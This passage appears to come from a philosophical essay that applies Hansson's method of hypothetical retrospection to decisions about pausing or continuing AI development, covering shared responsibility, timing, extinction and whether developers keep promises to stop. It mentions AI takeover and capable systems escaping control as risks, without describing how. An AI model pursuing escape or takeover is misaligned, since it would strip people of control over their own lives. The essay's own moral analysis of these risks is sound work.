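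The best explanation is probably that different people have different complaints. If a man promises to spend the same evening with two friends, he wrongs only the one he lets down, although he made a single decision. Likewise, a survivor of a takeover can complain that a developer endangered her, while a patient who died during a pause could have complained that a government kept a cure from him. On this interpretation, which goes beyond what Hansson wrote, the degree of unacceptability measures how much of a complaint remains after the chooser gives her best answer. That can vary from one future to another without new information.

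However, the chooser could have listed these complaints without imagining herself in the future. Kolker and colleagues also ask what the method adds to examining the consequences directly, and answer that it gives machines a procedure for choosing and justifying actions and helps humans judge more clearly. Hansson similarly says that the realism of hindsight adds "seriousness and concreteness" to moral reflection and can therefore change its result, just as imagining how a decision looks to the other people it affects can. He gives the example of careless acts that look indefensible after an accident, which people could have avoided by thinking about the accident beforehand.

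This is a good reply if the method finds moral reasons that already exist, but not if imagining a viewpoint is supposed to create them. A chooser who has looked back from the last branch should therefore look back from the earlier ones again, taking into account everything she has noticed. If her verdicts still differ, she should be able to name the person whose complaint explains the difference.

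### The future that is easiest to picture

Hypothetical retrospection works by making futures vivid, so it may favour those that are already easy to picture. Films have shown robot uprisings for decades, and anyone who has read about a police state can imagine living in one. It is harder to imagine a medicine that nobody discovered, or a slow transfer of power to AI systems in which no single day looks like a disaster. This bias may also explain why respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a higher median risk of disaster when the question named loss of control as the cause.

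Vividness sometimes improves judgment, because statistics can make people too calm. A report that mentions 62 million deaths a year may move its readers less than one dying patient would. Imagining the patient helps correct that, as long as the chooser gives similar attention to the futures she finds dull. She could write down her probability estimates before she imagines anything, and then ask somebody who fears each future to describe it, with every description equally long and detailed.

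These precautions describe the choice more clearly, but whether that would be enough is an open question. An experiment could test for bias by asking some people to consider a takeover first and others to consider a rival's victory first. If the order changed many of their verdicts, the method would be much less trustworthy.

### Who is choosing

No single company can bring about a joint pause, so a person can consistently advise Anthropic to continue and the American government to seek a joint pause. People often miss this when they argue about whether "we" should pause, because "we" may mean a company in one sentence and all of humanity in the next. Naming the chooser and listing only what that chooser can do removes much of the confusion.

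*Uncertainty and Control* (Hansson, 2017) distinguishes between what a person does not know and what she has not yet decided. A student's grade may be uncertain to the student because she doesn't know it, and to the teacher because he hasn't decided it. Similarly, the US government doesn't know whether China would join a pause, and the Chinese government hasn't decided. When each of five developers says that the others will carry on whatever happens, each is making a bad excuse, because it is treating as a fact about the world something that the five of them could decide together.

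Acts that are each defensible can add up to an indefensible result. Suppose a regulator licenses a dangerous training run because an auditor will test the model. The auditor runs the tests its contract requires and never claims that they are sufficient. A cloud company supplies the computers because the regulator has licensed the run, and the developer goes ahead because everyone else has approved. If the AI later takes over, each of them might give a fair defence of its own part, even though together they released a system that nobody had good reason to think safe.

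In Hansson's method, a chooser judges whether her own choice was right, so applying it may reveal no fault anywhere in this story. The four organisations have no way of deciding anything together, which makes it hard to treat them as a single chooser. But each could have refused to continue until somebody took responsibility for the whole. A clearer description of the choice would include that option, but it would not settle how much each organisation ought to sacrifice to insist on it, or how to divide the blame if none of them did. Answering those questions requires a further moral principle about shared responsibility.

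### When to look back

Suppose the leading states begin a five-year pause in 2027. After two years it may look like a harmful mistake, because patients have died, companies have shrunk and no AI disaster has happened. But by 2047 it may look wise, because researchers used the time to find a flaw that would have let the first very capable systems escape.

The quiet of 2029 does not show that the danger was small, and the discovery of the flaw cannot by itself justify a choice the states made before anyone knew of it. If the states had good reason in 2027 to expect such discoveries, they could already have cited it in 2029. Much of the disagreement between judgments made at different dates therefore comes from counting things the states could not have known when they chose.

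The date from which the chooser looks back can still legitimately affect the judgement, because a branch that stops in 2029 leaves out foreseeable effects that arrive later. In his lottery example, Hansson advised looking back once the outcome is known in every branch. For AI there may be no such date, since people could keep control of AI systems until 2047 and lose it in 2048. The chooser should look back from both early and late dates, and use the same dates for every option.

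Judging the choice only from a late date would make it too easy to forget the people it harmed early on. Kolker and colleagues leave for future work whether we can ignore the unhappiness an action causes someone if that person is compensated before the branch ends. Nobody can compensate a patient who died in 2028, so anyone defending the pause from the standpoint of 2047 still has to answer his complaint.

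Hansson also expects the differences between options to fade with time, which is plausible for many effects of AI policy. For example, it will probably matter little by 2077 which American company led in 2027.

Even when a harm is irreversible, the difference between the options can fade if the world stays dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing brings a 20 per cent chance of a permanent takeover by 2030 and pausing a 10 per cent chance. If humanity faces no further danger after 2030, the gap will still be ten percentage points in 2130. But if those who escape takeover by 2030 then face a 2 per cent risk of it every year under either option, the gap shrinks to 3.6 points after 50 years and 1.3 points after a hundred, because in most cases where humanity escaped an early takeover, it would have suffered a later one.

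Hansson judges the whole branch, not just its end, so the years before a takeover matter as well as the gap at a given date. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, people who escaped takeover in 2030 would keep control of their lives for about another 50 years on average. Better evidence about later risks would show how quickly the gap closes. But evidence about AI cannot resolve the moral question of how much those extra years should count when most of the people who would enjoy them are not yet born.

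### If nobody is left, or nobody minds

Hansson imagines an evaluator because no one would be left to look back after human extinction. He admits that this is an exception to his practice of using only realistic situations, so his reply that hindsight adds realism is weakest here. The chooser can partly avoid the problem by taking the viewpoint of people a week before the end, who know what is coming and can still judge the decision that caused it.

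It is less clear what the imagined evaluator should complain about afterwards. She can speak for the 8 billion people who were killed. But if wrongs depend on the complaints of actual people, nobody can complain on behalf of generations that will never exist. Extinction would then count only as the worst mass killing in history. Many people think the loss of all future generations makes extinction much worse. They would have to add a principle to that effect, because the evaluator has only the moral standards the chooser gave her.

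A population living under a rival or under AI systems could still judge, but its values might have changed so that it approved of its condition. Hansson notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams criticised Rawls for overlooking such changes when Rawls advised people to act so that they would never have to blame themselves. Hansson avoids the problem by having the chooser apply only the values she holds when she deliberates.

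The rule matters more for AI than for most decisions, because whoever ruled that population might also have shaped its values. If later approval could justify a choice, the choice followed by the most thorough indoctrination would be the best justified. Likewise, if people in a prosperous future grew up to despise everyone who had supported a pause, their contempt would not show that the pause had been wrong.

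Today's values may be mistaken. A slave owner in 1750 who judged his past actions by his own values might have found nothing to criticise. A chooser has some reason to reconsider her view now if she expects people to change their minds after hearing better arguments, but not if she expects them to change because a ruler controls what they read. She needs a principle for telling moral learning from manipulation, and Hansson's rule does not include one. The rule does allow for changes in mere preferences. If people came to like their daily lives under AI rule, less suffering would count against the original decision, though they would still have lost the power to change their rulers.

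### Promising to stop later

Many defences of continuing assume that the developer will stop when the danger becomes clear. Hansson's 2017 article explains why this is risky, using the example of whether one can open a box of chocolates and take only one piece. If a person fully controls her future actions, she can treat a series of decisions as one by making a plan and following it. Otherwise, she should predict her later choices as she would predict somebody else's.

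A developer's chance of stopping at the right moment can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose it faces a 10 per cent risk of causing a takeover if it never stops, and a 3 per cent risk if it stops at the right moment. A developer that is certain to stop then can use the lower figure. If it has only a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the risk is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 10, or 7.9 per cent. If the total risk of takeover were 5 per cent with the developer out of the field, and nothing else differed, continuing would be safer only if its chance of stopping were above about 71 per cent. These figures are invented, but a developer using the method must estimate its own chance of stopping.

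Hansson describes two people who confuse deciding what they will do with predicting it. A secret agent volunteers for a dangerous mission, although she knows more secrets than her colleagues, because she has decided never to talk under torture. She should instead have predicted whether she would talk. The other is a woman who wants to be faithful to her partner but is drinking in a bar with another man. She tells herself that she cannot control what happens, and she spends the night with him, when she should have decided to stay faithful.

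AI developers can make either mistake. A company that expects to give up a large lead at the most profitable moment in its history is like the secret agent, and one that says competition will force it to continue anyway is like the woman in the bar.

The record gives some evidence about which mistake is more likely. When Anthropic thought it might soon have to keep its pledge to stop, it dropped the pledge, but OpenAI interrupted its training for 11 days in September, somewhat to its own disadvantage. In another of Hansson's examples, someone who plans to go to the gym twice a week is deciding whether to buy a yearly card. A consumer adviser recommends waiting until she has formed the habit, since most beginners fail, but she thinks buying the card might help her keep to the plan. A developer could likewise build a record of small, inconvenient stops before anyone relies on it to make a large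 one. It could also let an outside body decide when it must stop, which would do more to keep it to its plan than the card would do for the gymgoer.

An outsider has to treat someone else's promise as a prediction, though it may still make sense to encourage the person to keep it. Hansson points out that doctors tell smokers they can quit if they really try, but when a patient fails, doctors look for ways to change the circumstances instead of blaming the patient. A government could likewise urge AI developers to keep their promises while preparing laws in case they don't. If its own plan relies on its successors to end a pause, the government should also predict whether they will.

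Better evidence about past conduct would improve these predictions, and the description of each option should include them. "Continue, and stop if the tests go badly" should become "continue, with perhaps an even chance that we will stop if the tests go badly". If a takeover followed, the directors could truthfully say that they had meant to stop. But if a careful outsider in 2026 would have thought they probably wouldn't, they would still have to explain why they had expected to.
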